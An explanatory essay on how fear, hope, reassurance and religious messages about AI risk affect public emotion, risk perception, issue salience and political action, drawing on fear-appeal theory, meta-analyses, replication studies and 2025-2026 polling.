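# Fear, hope and faith in public messages about AI risk, and how audiences respond

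## What kinds of message are meant, and how is a response to them measured?

Public messages about AI risk come from researchers, campaigners, companies, politicians and religious leaders, who tell ordinary people what artificial intelligence could do to them and what they might do about it. Some concern near-term harm, which people already experience or can easily picture, such as a lost job or a child's attachment to a chatbot. Others concern existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an article from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes two ways this could happen. Humanity could lose control to highly intelligent AI systems, or a dangerous group could use such systems to gain and keep unprecedented power over everyone else.

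AI governance means the laws, regulators, technical standards, company rules and international agreements that steer how developers build AI and how people use it. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts put the primary responsibility for AI risks on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable. So most people who hear a warning about AI cannot remove the danger themselves, but they can vote, write to a representative, donate or protest to put pressure on those who might.

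People disagree about what tone a warning about AI risk should take. A frightening message might spur people to act, or it might make them avoid the subject. A hopeful one might keep them motivated, or it might persuade them that someone else is dealing with the problem.

### Five kinds of message

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade people by describing a threat to them. The title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, "If anyone builds it, everyone dies", is a very plain example.

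A hope appeal admits the threat and says that a good outcome is possible if people act. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 is an example. It warned of losing control of civilisation, asked laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, and said that humanity could enjoy a flourishing future with AI. Reassurance also makes people feel better, but it lowers their worry by saying that the threat is small or that others are dealing with it. The investor Marc Andreessen argued that the threat is small in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he wrote that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will.

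A purpose message presents action as meaningful or as a duty, whatever the odds of success. 80,000 Hours comes close to this when it writes that there "aren't nearly enough people trying to address these challenges". It appeals to the need for the work without mentioning the chance of success.

A religious or spiritual message is based on a faith's authority, teaching or practice, or on a sense of the sacred. One example is the papal encyclical of 2026, a formal letter of Catholic teaching that discusses AI.

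These kinds overlap. Religious messages are defined by the basis for their claims, and the other four kinds by what they tell the audience about the threat and about acting on it, so a sermon can frighten, reassure or call to duty. Secular texts also mix kinds. Within a few sentences, the 80,000 Hours article promises help with problems that nobody can currently solve, warns of extinction, and reports that only a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI. If a reader of that passage then changed career, nobody could tell which sentence had prompted the change.

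### From feeling to action

Researchers measure the response to a message at several points, ranging roughly from what happens inside a person to what other people can see.

| Response | What it means | A question or record that would measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotion | What a person feels during or just after the message | How afraid, or how hopeful, do you feel right now? |
| Risk perception | How likely and how severe a person judges the danger to be | How likely is it that people lose control of AI, and how bad would that be? |
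| Salience | How high the issue ranks among the problems a person thinks important | What is the most important problem facing the country? |
| Policy support | Agreement with a named measure | Do you favour a law that requires safety tests before release? |
| Intention | What a person says they will do | How likely are you to write to your representative? |
| Action | What a person is observed to do | A signature, a donation, a letter, attendance at a meeting |

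To study what a message makes people feel, researchers need to ask about the feeling itself, not only what people fear. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) collected the fears, hopes and overall hopefulness of 330 people who resembled the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. These participants feared AI getting out of control and saw only a few benefits. But a person can list loss of control as a fear without feeling afraid at the time, so a list of fears is closer to a measure of risk perception than of emotion.

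The order of the rows is a convenience, since people sometimes sign a petition because a friend asked and form a view of the danger afterwards. The sequence still helps explain why a message can succeed at one step and fail at the next, because each step needs something that the previous one does not supply. A film about killer robots can frighten people who do not believe in killer robots. Someone who does believe in the danger may be more concerned with paying the rent and caring for a sick parent. People can also support a policy on an issue that has little salience for them, because agreeing with a proposal in a survey takes no effort and requires no prior interest in the subject. Going from support to intention takes some efficacy, the belief that a response works and that one can carry it out, alone or with others. This belief is central to the theory of fear appeals. People who intend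 to act may still not do so.

The US midterm elections of November 2026 provide an example of the last steps. In the exit polls behind CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), large majorities opposed building an AI data centre in their own community, and these opponents as a whole mostly backed Democrats. Most self-identified Republicans were also opposed, but they still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Their votes may be consistent with their opposition, since some Republican candidates oppose data centres too. But a campaigner who had turned a Republican voter against data centres could not count on having changed that person's vote.

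### Concern without priority: the Seismic survey

Of these gaps, the one between risk perception and salience is the best documented for AI. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland, and published the results that July as *On the Razor's Edge*. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on the survey and reports that about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, a level it describes as steady across various polls. Yet respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

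The two results are compatible because a question about concern lets people worry about everything at once, while a ranking makes them choose. In the same survey, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, close to the 60% concerned about loss of control. The figure for loss of control probably shows that people find it reasonable to worry about when a pollster brings it up, and probably shows little about how often they think about it otherwise.

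Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the low ranking matters for policy because, according to earlier political science, elites and institutions settle issues of low salience and a popular mandate counts for less. The majority support for AI regulation that they say much research has found would then carry little force. They also offer a more hopeful reading of the ranking, in which the public sees AI as one of many pressures that make life less stable. A Swedish follow-up by the think tank Futurion (2026) fits this reading. Swedes named war and terrorism, and crime and violence, as the biggest problems in society, and they expected AI to make both worse. People with these views could care a good deal about AI's effects and still never put "AI" on a list of problems. However, Seismic wants to mobilise the public, and this reading supports its paper's recommended strategy of campaigning on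 jobs and children.

### Where AI ranked in 2026

The ranking has mostly held in the United States through the year of heavy AI news since the Seismic fieldwork, at least when people answer in their own words. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a July Pew Research Center survey that asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. Economic issues drew 29% of answers, government ethics and reform 9%, and immigration 7%. AI fell below the 4% cut-off for Pew's published list.

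Polls closer to the vote had similar results. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey that put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), published on election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which leaves about three in ten for all other issues combined.

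AI ranks much higher among people's concerns when the pollster lists it as an option. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* summarises a 2026 poll by the research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*, relaying reporting by NDTV World, says a September poll by Emerson found AI regulation immediately behind immigration and gasoline prices among issues that mattered to US voters. In the CBS News exit polls, AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

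These results conflict less than they seem to. Public First asked about the next five years, and people may well expect AI to become a serious problem without considering it one today. Public First also let respondents name several concerns, while Pew allowed only one. Opposition to data centres is poor evidence of worry about extinction, since people may object to their use of local power and water. None of these polls is enough to establish a trend, because none repeats Seismic's question in the same five countries.

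The 2025 finding, in its strict form, still holds for the United States, where many people worry about AI but very few name it as their top issue. Outside the United States, the 2026 evidence is thinner and points to a higher ranking. Alec Tyson, lead pollster at Ipsos Public Affairs, attributes the American result to competition among issues. He says in TechYes' *Ai midterm elections data centers jobs* (2026) that the top issues share a limited amount of "oxygen" and that a new one needs an acute or powerful concern behind it to break through. Party politics may add to this. In the Pew survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share for any of the twelve policy areas listed, so few voters hear their own side say the election is about AI.

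### How an experiment isolates the effect of a message

None of these polls can show how a message affects people. If people who have read warnings about extinction are more worried than people who have not, the warnings may have worried them, or worried people may seek out warnings. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to read different texts, then asking everyone the same questions. With enough people, the groups are alike on average in age, politics, prior worry and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the texts caused the difference. GovAI's *Appendix B*, the questionnaire from an American survey published in 2019, describes the usual design, in which each respondent had an equal chance of being assigned to any group in every survey experiment. Often one group serves as the control and reads something neutral or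 nothing.

Seismic took a different approach in a later message test, asking people which message they found most compelling. This records their opinion of the messages, but people can be wrong about what would move them.

A manipulation check is a question that tests whether a text produced the state it was meant to produce, such as fear or hope. If an article meant to frighten readers leaves both their fear and their support for regulation no higher than the control group's, the article was too weak for the study to show much about the effects of fear. If readers of a "hopeful" article come away thinking the danger is smaller, the article has worked at least partly as reassurance.

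Mediation is the statistical claim that a message works through a measured middle step, such as felt fear. In the simplest version, the researcher estimates how much the message raises fear (*a*) and how much higher support for regulation is for each extra point of fear among people who read the same message (*b*). The indirect effect is *a* × *b*, and the message's total effect is this product plus any remaining direct effect. If an article raised fear by 0.5 points, and each extra point of fear went with 0.2 points more support, fear would account for 0.1 points of the article's effect on support.

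The least secure estimate is *b*, the effect of fear on support for regulation, because the experiment randomised only who read the article, not who became frightened by it. Readers who distrust technology companies may both frighten more easily and favour regulation more, in which case *b* would be positive even if fear had no effect. Statistical controls help only with the differences the researcher measured. A stronger test would be a further experiment in which the researcher changed fear separately and checked whether support changed too.

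## When does fear lead to action, and when to avoidance?

Experiments on fear appeals go back to the 1950s, and for decades their results conflicted. More frightening messages persuaded more people in some experiments, but in others frightening messages had no effect or made people less willing to follow the advice. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, the communication researcher Kim Witte (1992) proposed the extended parallel process model to explain both outcomes.

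### The extended parallel process model

In the model, a person who receives a warning first judges how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, she does nothing. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American authorities announced that 80 million households should test for it. The test was simple and cheap, but few people responded, because they underestimated the harm and assumed that their own homes had less radon than average.

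If the threat does seem serious and personal, she becomes afraid and judges her efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether she could carry it out. When the message doesn't address these questions, she relies on past experience and her existing beliefs.

When people frightened by a warning think they can avert the threat, they turn to danger control, which means acting on the threat itself. Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen, for example, will wear it at the beach. People who think they can't avert the threat turn to fear control and manage the feeling instead. They may avoid the subject, deny the danger, or turn against the messenger, for instance by deciding that the warning is manipulative. A greater perceived threat strengthens either response, so the same warning can move one person to act and make another stop reading.

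Witte calls the point where perceived threat overtakes perceived efficacy the critical point. People with high perceived efficacy never reach it, so a stronger warning keeps making them more willing to act. People with very low perceived efficacy reach it at once. For those in between, a stronger warning increases willingness to act until the threat starts to look insurmountable. They then stop trying to deal with the danger and try to manage their fear instead.

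In Witte's account, people accept a fear appeal because they think the threat is real and the response works, while the fear itself leads them to reject it. A campaigner who follows this model wants people to take the danger seriously and feel able to deal with it, but sees no value in frightening them further for its own sake.

The model also gives a reason why reassurance can fail. After the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, officials in several European countries tried to reassure the public about their own reactors. Witte cites a French poll taken near two nuclear power stations. In it, 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. The officials talked about the size of the threat, but people were more interested in what could be done about it.

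### Scoring two messages about AI

In the 1995 chapter, Witte turned the comparison of threat and efficacy into a score. A researcher asks people several questions about each, adds up the answers, and subtracts one total from the other:

score = perceived efficacy − perceived threat

A positive score predicts danger control, and a negative score predicts fear control.

Suppose two messages warn that companies may build AI systems nobody can control. Only the second adds that the state legislature will soon vote on a bill to require safety tests, that legislators take calls from constituents seriously, and that a call takes two minutes. One reader of each message answers eight questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The numbers below are invented.

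| | Warning only | Warning plus a feasible act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity (two questions) | 7 + 6 | 7 + 6 |
| Likelihood of being harmed (two questions) | 6 + 5 | 6 + 5 |
| **Threat total** | 24 | 24 |
| Response efficacy (two questions) | 2 + 2 | 6 + 6 |
| Self-efficacy (two questions) | 3 + 3 | 7 + 7 |
| **Efficacy total** | 10 | 26 |
| **Score** | 10 − 24 = −14 | 26 − 24 = +2 |

The rule predicts that the first reader will avoid the subject or dismiss the warning and the second will be inclined to call. For an audience like the first reader, Witte advises concentrating on efficacy, since the perceived threat is already high. For an audience with a positive score, Witte recommends reminding people of the threat as well, to keep them motivated.

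A point on a threat scale may not be worth the same as a point on an efficacy scale, so Witte standardises the answers before subtracting. Each result becomes a number of standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers spread) above or below the sample's average. If threat totals averaged 22 with a standard deviation of 4, both readers would be at +0.5 on threat. If efficacy totals averaged 18 with a standard deviation of 8, the first reader would be at −1 on efficacy and the second at +1. Subtracting threat from efficacy would give them final scores of −1.5 and +0.5.

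However, standardising makes the scores average zero whatever the sample feels. Even in an audience that feels helpless about AI, some people will score above zero because they feel slightly less helpless than the rest. A campaigner can therefore use the rule to compare people within an audience, but not to find out whether the whole public is in fear control. The rule can also give a positive score to someone who sees almost no threat, although according to the model that person will do nothing.

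Some researchers multiply likelihood, severity and efficacy instead of subtracting, so that a person has no motivation to act if any one of them is zero (National Cancer Institute, *Perceived Severity*, 2020). This seems more plausible at the extremes, since someone who is certain that calling a legislator is useless has no reason to call, however serious the danger.

Witte first tested the rule in a pilot study, in which forty students read a message about preventing AIDS. Those with positive scores had more favourable attitudes to condoms than those with negative scores, but the difference in their intentions to use condoms was small enough to be chance. The difference in attitudes is hard to interpret because one of the efficacy questions asked whether condoms prevent AIDS. Students who already approved of condoms could have scored well on both measures even if the message had changed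 nothing.

### What fear appeals do on average

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) was a much larger test, a meta-analysis that pooled earlier experiments on 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 people in total. Each experiment compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a less frightening one, a neutral one or none, and then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

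The average effect was *d* = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), where *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. Assuming a bell-shaped spread, the average person who saw the more frightening message was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. Co-author Dolores Albarracín told Medical Xpress (2015) that this effect is small and that fear appeals are no panacea. She thought that teaching people the skills to change their behaviour would be more effective in most contexts.

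Warnings had an effect of 0.43 in the 92 samples whose messages included an efficacy statement and 0.21 in the 154 whose messages did not. Warnings without such a statement worked less well, but on average they did not backfire.

Some evidence also supports the model's first step, the judgement of threat. Messages that stressed both how severe a danger was and how exposed the audience was to it changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Those that stressed only severity changed attitudes and intentions, but the interval for their effect on behaviour included zero (−0.08 to 0.42).

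The evidence on very frightening messages is weaker. Only 21 samples compared high with moderate levels of threatening content. The difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24, wide enough for a modest gain or a modest loss. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that extra fear adds nothing beyond a certain level, and they ask for further research to confirm it.

Frightening people is much easier than persuading them. In the 71 samples where researchers asked people how afraid they felt, the messages raised fear by one standard deviation but moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by only 0.30. Road safety may be an extreme case. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) found a large correlation, 0.64, between seeing a threatening message and feeling afraid. But in Tannenbaum and colleagues' 27 samples on driving safety,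 the average effect on persuasion was only 0.11, and its interval included zero.

The individual experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues list also vary widely around the averages. In Wong and Cappella's experiment on smoking, with about 550 participants, the threatening message had no effect on intentions in the low-efficacy condition (−0.01) and a large effect in the high-efficacy condition (0.81), as Witte would predict. In a smaller experiment by Ordoñana and colleagues, the threat worked about equally well without an efficacy message (0.59) and with one (0.52).

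### Why a stricter analysis disagrees

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, were less favourable to warnings that stand alone. They included only experiments that measured behaviour and tested every combination of high and low threat and efficacy. Six studies qualified. Each factor changed behaviour only when the other was high (*d* = 0.31 for threat, *d* = 0.71 for efficacy). They concluded that communicators should use threat only after pilot studies have shown that their intervention raises efficacy.

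The teams disagree partly because they counted different things as success. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into a single figure for each sample, though most samples had data on only one of these. A message that made people disapprove of smoking could therefore count as effective even if nobody had checked whether they smoked less.

The teams also measured low efficacy differently. Tannenbaum and colleagues sorted messages by whether they contained an efficacy statement, but people can feel able to act without one. A tetanus warning that never mentions the vaccine will reach many people who already know about it and where to get it. In Witte's model these people have high efficacy, so some of the 0.21 effect of bare warnings could come from them. The 0.43 and 0.21 figures also come from different studies, which may have differed in other ways, as Tannenbaum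 and colleagues acknowledge.

The stricter analysis includes only six studies, so one unusual experiment could change its result, and finding no effect of threat under low efficacy isn't good evidence that the effect is zero.

I think the larger analysis makes it unlikely that warnings usually backfire, and both analyses support pairing a warning with a response that people believe in. It is still unclear whether a warning alone changes the behaviour of people who feel helpless, and the six experiments test this more directly than the 248 samples do.

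According to *Change of risk behaviour in young people*, an evaluation of an injury-prevention programme, Kok and colleagues criticised the evidence for frightening pictures on cigarette packets because the studies did not account for how confident smokers were that they could quit. Several groups of researchers replied that Kok and colleagues had read the literature one-sidedly.

More recent research includes many studies but little evidence about behaviour. The 2024 systematic review *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covered 54 articles, 42 of them from 2020 onwards. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. In the only study that measured behaviour, people were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine after seeing a flipchart with a fear appeal than after seeing one without.

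### Do reminders of death make people defensive?

Terror management theory offers a different reason why a warning might fail. It holds that people manage their anxiety about death by protecting their self-esteem and their cultural worldview, the shared beliefs that make life seem meaningful. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend both more strongly. In a typical experiment, some people write about their own death and others about something unrelated, and then everyone judges a person who praises or criticises their country. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will judge the critic more harshly.

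Terror management theory predicts two reactions to warnings that mention death. At first, people dispute the information to avoid thinking about dying. Later, they try to bolster their self-esteem, so someone who feels more attractive with a tan might respond to a message about fatal skin cancer by becoming more attached to tanning. Witte's remedy would be to include a believable way to reduce the danger, but on this theory the mention of death itself helps cause these reactions.

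Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions of this kind and found support for none of them, though some of the averages were in the direction the theory predicts. When messages asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, the average effect was −0.11 if the message mentioned death and 0.48 if it didn't. But the first figure comes from 18 samples and the second from 6, and their confidence intervals overlap.

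The theory's central experiment, a classic study from 1994, has also failed to replicate. Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) report the attempt in *Many Labs 4*. A failed replication is hard to interpret, because the original finding may have been false, the conditions may have differed in a way that mattered, or the new team may have run the study badly. Klein and colleagues therefore ran the study both with and without the original researchers' involvement. According to the 2019 preprint, 21 laboratories tested 2,220 participants and could not reproduce the effect under any conditions.

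Statisticians then reanalysed the data in many ways to see whether the result depended on choices such as which participants to include. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reports that most of these analyses gave evidence against the effect. Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022) also failed to find the effect in Norway. Their first experiment, reported in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, tested 101 people for a rise in patriotism.

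The replication evidence is stronger for an earlier step in the theory. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife et al., 2025) tested 3,447 people in 11 countries and confirmed that researchers can bring death-related thoughts to mind. The other replications are therefore less likely to have failed because reminders of death don't prompt such thoughts at all. The study doesn't show that people become defensive when they have these thoughts.

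Defenders of terror management theory can point to over 800 studies of the idea that reminders of death shift people's values. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a critical blog post, attributes that count to a meta-analysis by Chen and colleagues. But a published literature can look convincing if journals mostly accept positive results. The multi-laboratory replications are much less prone to this problem because the researchers set out their plans in advance. At present the theory gives campaigners little reason to keep death out of a warning, though this doesn't settle how people respond to warnings of human extinction.

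### From private precautions to political action

Most of the evidence on fear appeals concerns people protecting their own health. Of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples, 202 were about health and 13 were about the environment or society. Those 13 averaged an effect of 0.24, close to the overall figure, but the interval was wide, from 0.02 to 0.45. University students made up 145 of the 248 samples.

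Someone can be completely confident that she is able to call a legislator about an AI bill and still see little point in calling. Her call lowers risk only if enough other people also press for the bill, the legislature passes it and developers comply. If all of that happens, she benefits even if she never called. Wearing sunscreen, by contrast, lowers her own risk whatever her neighbours do.

Witte's rule can predict avoidance even when a message names an easy act, if the reader doubts that the act will work. In the invented example, the reader of the second message gave 7 + 7 for self-efficacy and 6 + 6 for response efficacy. Suppose she still finds the call easy but doubts that it will achieve anything, and gives 3 + 3 for response efficacy. Her efficacy total falls from 26 to 20 and her score from +2 to −4, so the rule now predicts avoidance.

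A message about AI policy probably also has to convince people that they can succeed together, a belief called collective efficacy. Witte's questions cover only whether the response works and whether the individual can carry it out. A researcher could add questions about joint action, but evidence from messages about sunscreen and condoms gives little idea of how much collective efficacy would matter.

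Radon is politically easier to address than AI risk. The risk-communication specialist Peter Sandman, whom Witte quotes, wrote that solving the radon problem "offends no industry and costs no jobs" and requires action by individuals rather than government. Regulating AI requires government action and may meet opposition from a wealthy industry. If people ignored the radon warnings when the remedy was this easy, campaigners can't assume that awareness of AI risk will be enough to make people act.

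Some people may also be in fear control before they read any message about AI. Witte suggested, as an approximate comparison, that people see high threat and low efficacy in hazards that are both dreaded and poorly understood, such as radioactive waste and DNA technology. Advanced AI seems to fit that description. If it does, another vivid account of the danger would be the wrong message for much of the public.

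In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, fear appeals also had a larger effect when they recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated (an effect size of 0.43), than when they recommended something people must keep doing (0.21). If this carries over to AI risk, a frightening message would be better at getting people to sign a petition than at keeping them in a campaign for years.

Who delivers the message may also matter, but Tannenbaum and colleagues couldn't test this because too few studies described the source in enough detail and many fear appeals are public service announcements. Some prominent warnings about AI come from people who run the companies building it, and an audience might reasonably treat those warnings differently from a health agency's advice.

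Witte's distinction between danger control and fear control is difficult to apply to politics. Witte counts angry protests by people living next to a nuclear reactor as fear control, because they are coping with their fear by lashing out at those who seem responsible. But a campaign to regulate AI may want people to protest outside a developer's office. A researcher who used Witte's categories unchanged would record that protest as a rejection of the campaign's message.

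## How does hope differ from reassurance?

Warnings persuade better, on average, when they come with a response that people believe in, and many campaigners conclude that they should follow bad news with hope. Hope and reassurance can both cheer people up, but hope persuades them that they might still prevent the danger, while reassurance persuades them that it is under control. Audiences easily confuse the two. The data scientist Hannah Ritchie has argued that people can tackle climate change "if we get a move on", but in Sustainability by Numbers' *Anger, sadness, guilt, hope*, she complains that readers often take her to mean "Relax guys".

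### Two definitions of hope

The psychologist Richard Lazarus describes hope as an emotion people feel when they want a good outcome but don't know whether they will get it. A patient waiting for a biopsy result can hope that the lump is harmless. Once the doctor confirms that it is, she feels relief instead. *Neither hope nor fear*, a paper on how conservationists talk about wildlife, also says that hope can exist only while the future is uncertain, and uses this to distinguish it from optimism. An optimist expects things to go well, but people can hope for something they think is unlikely.

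The psychologist C. R. Snyder defined hope as a way of thinking in which a person has a goal, sees routes to it (pathways) and believes that she can take them (agency). Swim (2023), in *Hope for helping the earth*, calls these the "ways" and the "will". A voter who wants AI regulated has the will without the ways if she is determined to help but doesn't know where to start. Another may know which committee is considering a bill but doubt that she will ever write to it.

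Snyder's pathways and agency look a lot like the efficacy beliefs in the theory of fear appeals. Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope*, note that some researchers would call them efficacy and keep the word "hope" for the feeling. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it also affects how to interpret the experiments. If people act after a message gives them a workable plan, the plan may have prompted the action and the hopeful feeling may have been a side effect.

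Reassurance removes something that each definition of hope includes. If the danger is tiny, or if experts are sure to deal with it, the outcome is no longer in doubt and listeners don't need a way to achieve it. They may feel as good after a reassuring message as after a hopeful one, so a manipulation check also has to measure how serious they think the danger is after the message and whether they think avoiding it depends on what people do.

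### Three sentences about AI

These invented sentences would all sound encouraging at a public meeting.

| Sentence | Admits a serious danger? | Leaves the outcome open? | Gives the listener a route? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The AI companies have excellent safety teams, and they will have this under control long before it matters." | Barely | No | No |
| "We could lose control of AI, but the law can still require safety tests if enough of us demand them this year." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
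| "We could lose control of AI, but I'm hopeful that researchers will find a way to prevent it." | Yes | Yes | No |

The sentence about safety teams is reassurance, and the one about safety tests is hope under either definition. The sentence about researchers is harder to classify, although it is the only one that contains the word "hopeful". It meets Lazarus's definition because the speaker wants a good outcome and isn't sure of it. But most listeners aren't AI researchers and could reasonably conclude that other people are handling the problem and they don't need to act, so for them the sentence may work as reassurance.

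A speaker could make a reassuring message about researchers hopeful by adding what the researchers need from the audience, such as support for public funding that the legislature will vote on next month. Small changes can also have the opposite effect. Replacing "can still" with "will soon" in "the law can still require safety tests" turns a call to act into a forecast.

### What hopeful people hope for

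Climate researchers have measured this difference for more than a decade. Maria Ojala's 2012 study of young people separated "constructive" hope from hope based on denial, according to a summary in NAAEE's *Hope Is Important for Engaging Young People in Environmental Issues*. Constructive hope was associated with more environmentally friendly behaviour, and hope based on denial with less.

Researchers extended the idea to politics with two national surveys in the United States in 2013. In April, they asked adults who accepted that the world was warming what, if anything, made them hopeful that people could reduce it. The most common reply, from 17% of those who answered, was that they weren't hopeful. Another 16% mentioned people making an effort, and 15% growing awareness. A smaller group trusted God or nature to put things right.

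In December the researchers turned replies like these into statements and asked 1,310 adults how far they agreed. Constructive hope meant agreeing that people would solve the problem, and false hope meant agreeing that nobody needed to worry because nature or technology would solve it. The survey also covered constructive doubt, the view that most people don't know enough or aren't willing to act, and fatalistic doubt, the view that it's too late or that humans can't affect the climate at all.

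The table gives standardised coefficients. Each is the difference in the outcome, measured in standard deviations, between people who are one standard deviation apart on that belief but score the same on the other three.

| Belief | Support for climate policies | Intention to act politically |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constructive hope | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| False hope | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Constructive doubt | 0.14 | 0.09 |
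| Fatalistic doubt | −0.25 | −0.29 |

So a certain kind of doubt went with more engagement. Constructive hope was also more strongly linked to political intentions among people who doubted that others were doing enough. False hope and fatalistic doubt tended to occur in the same people (a correlation of 0.64). One is cheerful and the other bleak, but both put the outcome beyond human control. On this evidence, someone who is completely reassured may have more in common with a fatalist than with a hopeful activist.

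The wording of the questions weakens these results a little. The false-hope statements included "We don't need to worry", and people who agree with that will see less need for climate laws, so some of the negative relationship is built into the question. The constructive-hope statements included a prediction that the world's nations will cooperate, which is close to reassurance that others are dealing with the problem, yet people who agreed were more willing to act themselves. People who trust others to act don't seem to be passive as long as they still think effort is necessary.

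Geiger and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pooled 46 climate studies, 39 of which reported a correlation between hope and engagement. They counted taking action, intending to act, supporting policies and seeking information as engagement. The average correlation was 0.18, but it depended heavily on what people were hopeful about. It was 0.40 for hope about actions people could take themselves, alone or with others, 0.25 for hope about reaching a goal or solution, and 0.13 for hope about climate change in general. For hope that rested on denying the problem, it was −0.40.

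Ojala's later review, *Hope and climate-change engagement from a psychological perspective* (2022), adds that hope as a belief is consistently linked to engagement, while results for hope as a feeling are more mixed. Geiger and colleagues tested for this difference and found that it was small enough to be due to chance.

None of these correlations shows that hope makes people act, because acting may also make people hopeful. In interviews at a climate march, some participants said they had felt no hope until they arrived and saw the crowd, while others still had none but had come from a sense of duty. Efficacy could also explain both hope and action. Geiger and colleagues cite work by van Zomeren and co-authors in which the positive link between hope and climate engagement disappeared or reversed after the researchers controlled for efficacy.

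### What happens when researchers try to raise hope

Experiments are much less encouraging than the surveys. Geiger and colleagues pooled 33 attempts to raise hope, from 24 studies. The average effect on engagement was *d* = 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.17), which would be hard to notice in a campaign. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who received the hopeful treatment was more engaged than about 53% of the comparison group.

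The most common type of message, with 12 examples, told people that society could deal with climate change. Some described recent policies, and others showed solar panels or marches. Most people would probably call these messages hopeful. Their average effect was 0.05, which could easily be chance. Messages about what the reader could personally achieve did somewhat better (0.18). One, for example, explained that a government agency was likely to take citizens' comments into account. But only two experiments tested such messages, and this result could be chance too.

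The largest effect, 0.49, came from two long exercises, a training programme and a computer simulation. This is weak evidence that the exercises themselves had such a large effect, because these appear to be the two studies that had no control group and only compared participants before and after. Participants may have become more engaged for other reasons, or given the answers they thought the organisers wanted.

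Swim's slides describe a training programme of this kind for educators who talk to the public about climate change. On a scale from 0 ("never") to 8 ("every day"), the educators reported discussing climate change with visitors at 2.86 before the training and 4.19 at least six months after it. Discussions increased most among those who had come to see more ways of raising the subject, whereas a gain in will made little difference. This is again a correlation, but it suggests that Snyder's pathways may be the more useful part of hope to teach. However, they may be hard to teach in a few sentences. *With a little help from my friends*, a follow-up to the pooled analysis, warns that the short media messages in most studies may not easily produce hope about taking action, and examines social support as an alternative.

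On average, the messages raised hope by only 0.31 standard deviations, which may have been too little to prompt more action. But if more hope led to more action, the messages that raised hope most should also have raised engagement most. They did so only when the analysis included one extreme result, from the research on the educators' training. Without it, the slope was slightly negative and could have been zero. Geiger and colleagues therefore suggest that hope may be incidental and that something else, such as efficacy, increases engagement.

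These experiments also give little support to the opposite worry, that hope makes people complacent. On average, the pooled messages didn't make audiences less engaged. Mindwise's *Does it help to hope (in the context of climate change)?* argues that hope makes people feel better about a problem without solving it, and can lead them to see possibilities that don't exist. That may be true of some people. Only three of the 24 studies looked for effects after the session, so they don't show whether hope keeps people going over months, when its defenders expect it to help most.

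### When good news lowers the perceived danger

People who favour positive messages often argue that the public is tired of fear. Troy et al. (2025), in *Can you picture it*, cite surveys that found climate fatigue and interviews in which people wanted more positive messages, but they say the effect of constant fear is actively debated. The messages people want to read may also differ from those that would change their behaviour.

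Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested how people respond to the news that global carbon emissions had stopped growing in 2014 for the first time in 40 years. They gave 431 people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Compared with the pessimistic message, the optimistic one made climate change seem less distressing and less of a personal risk, and it motivated people less to help reduce climate change. The optimistic message didn't make people feel more effective, although the researchers had thought it might.

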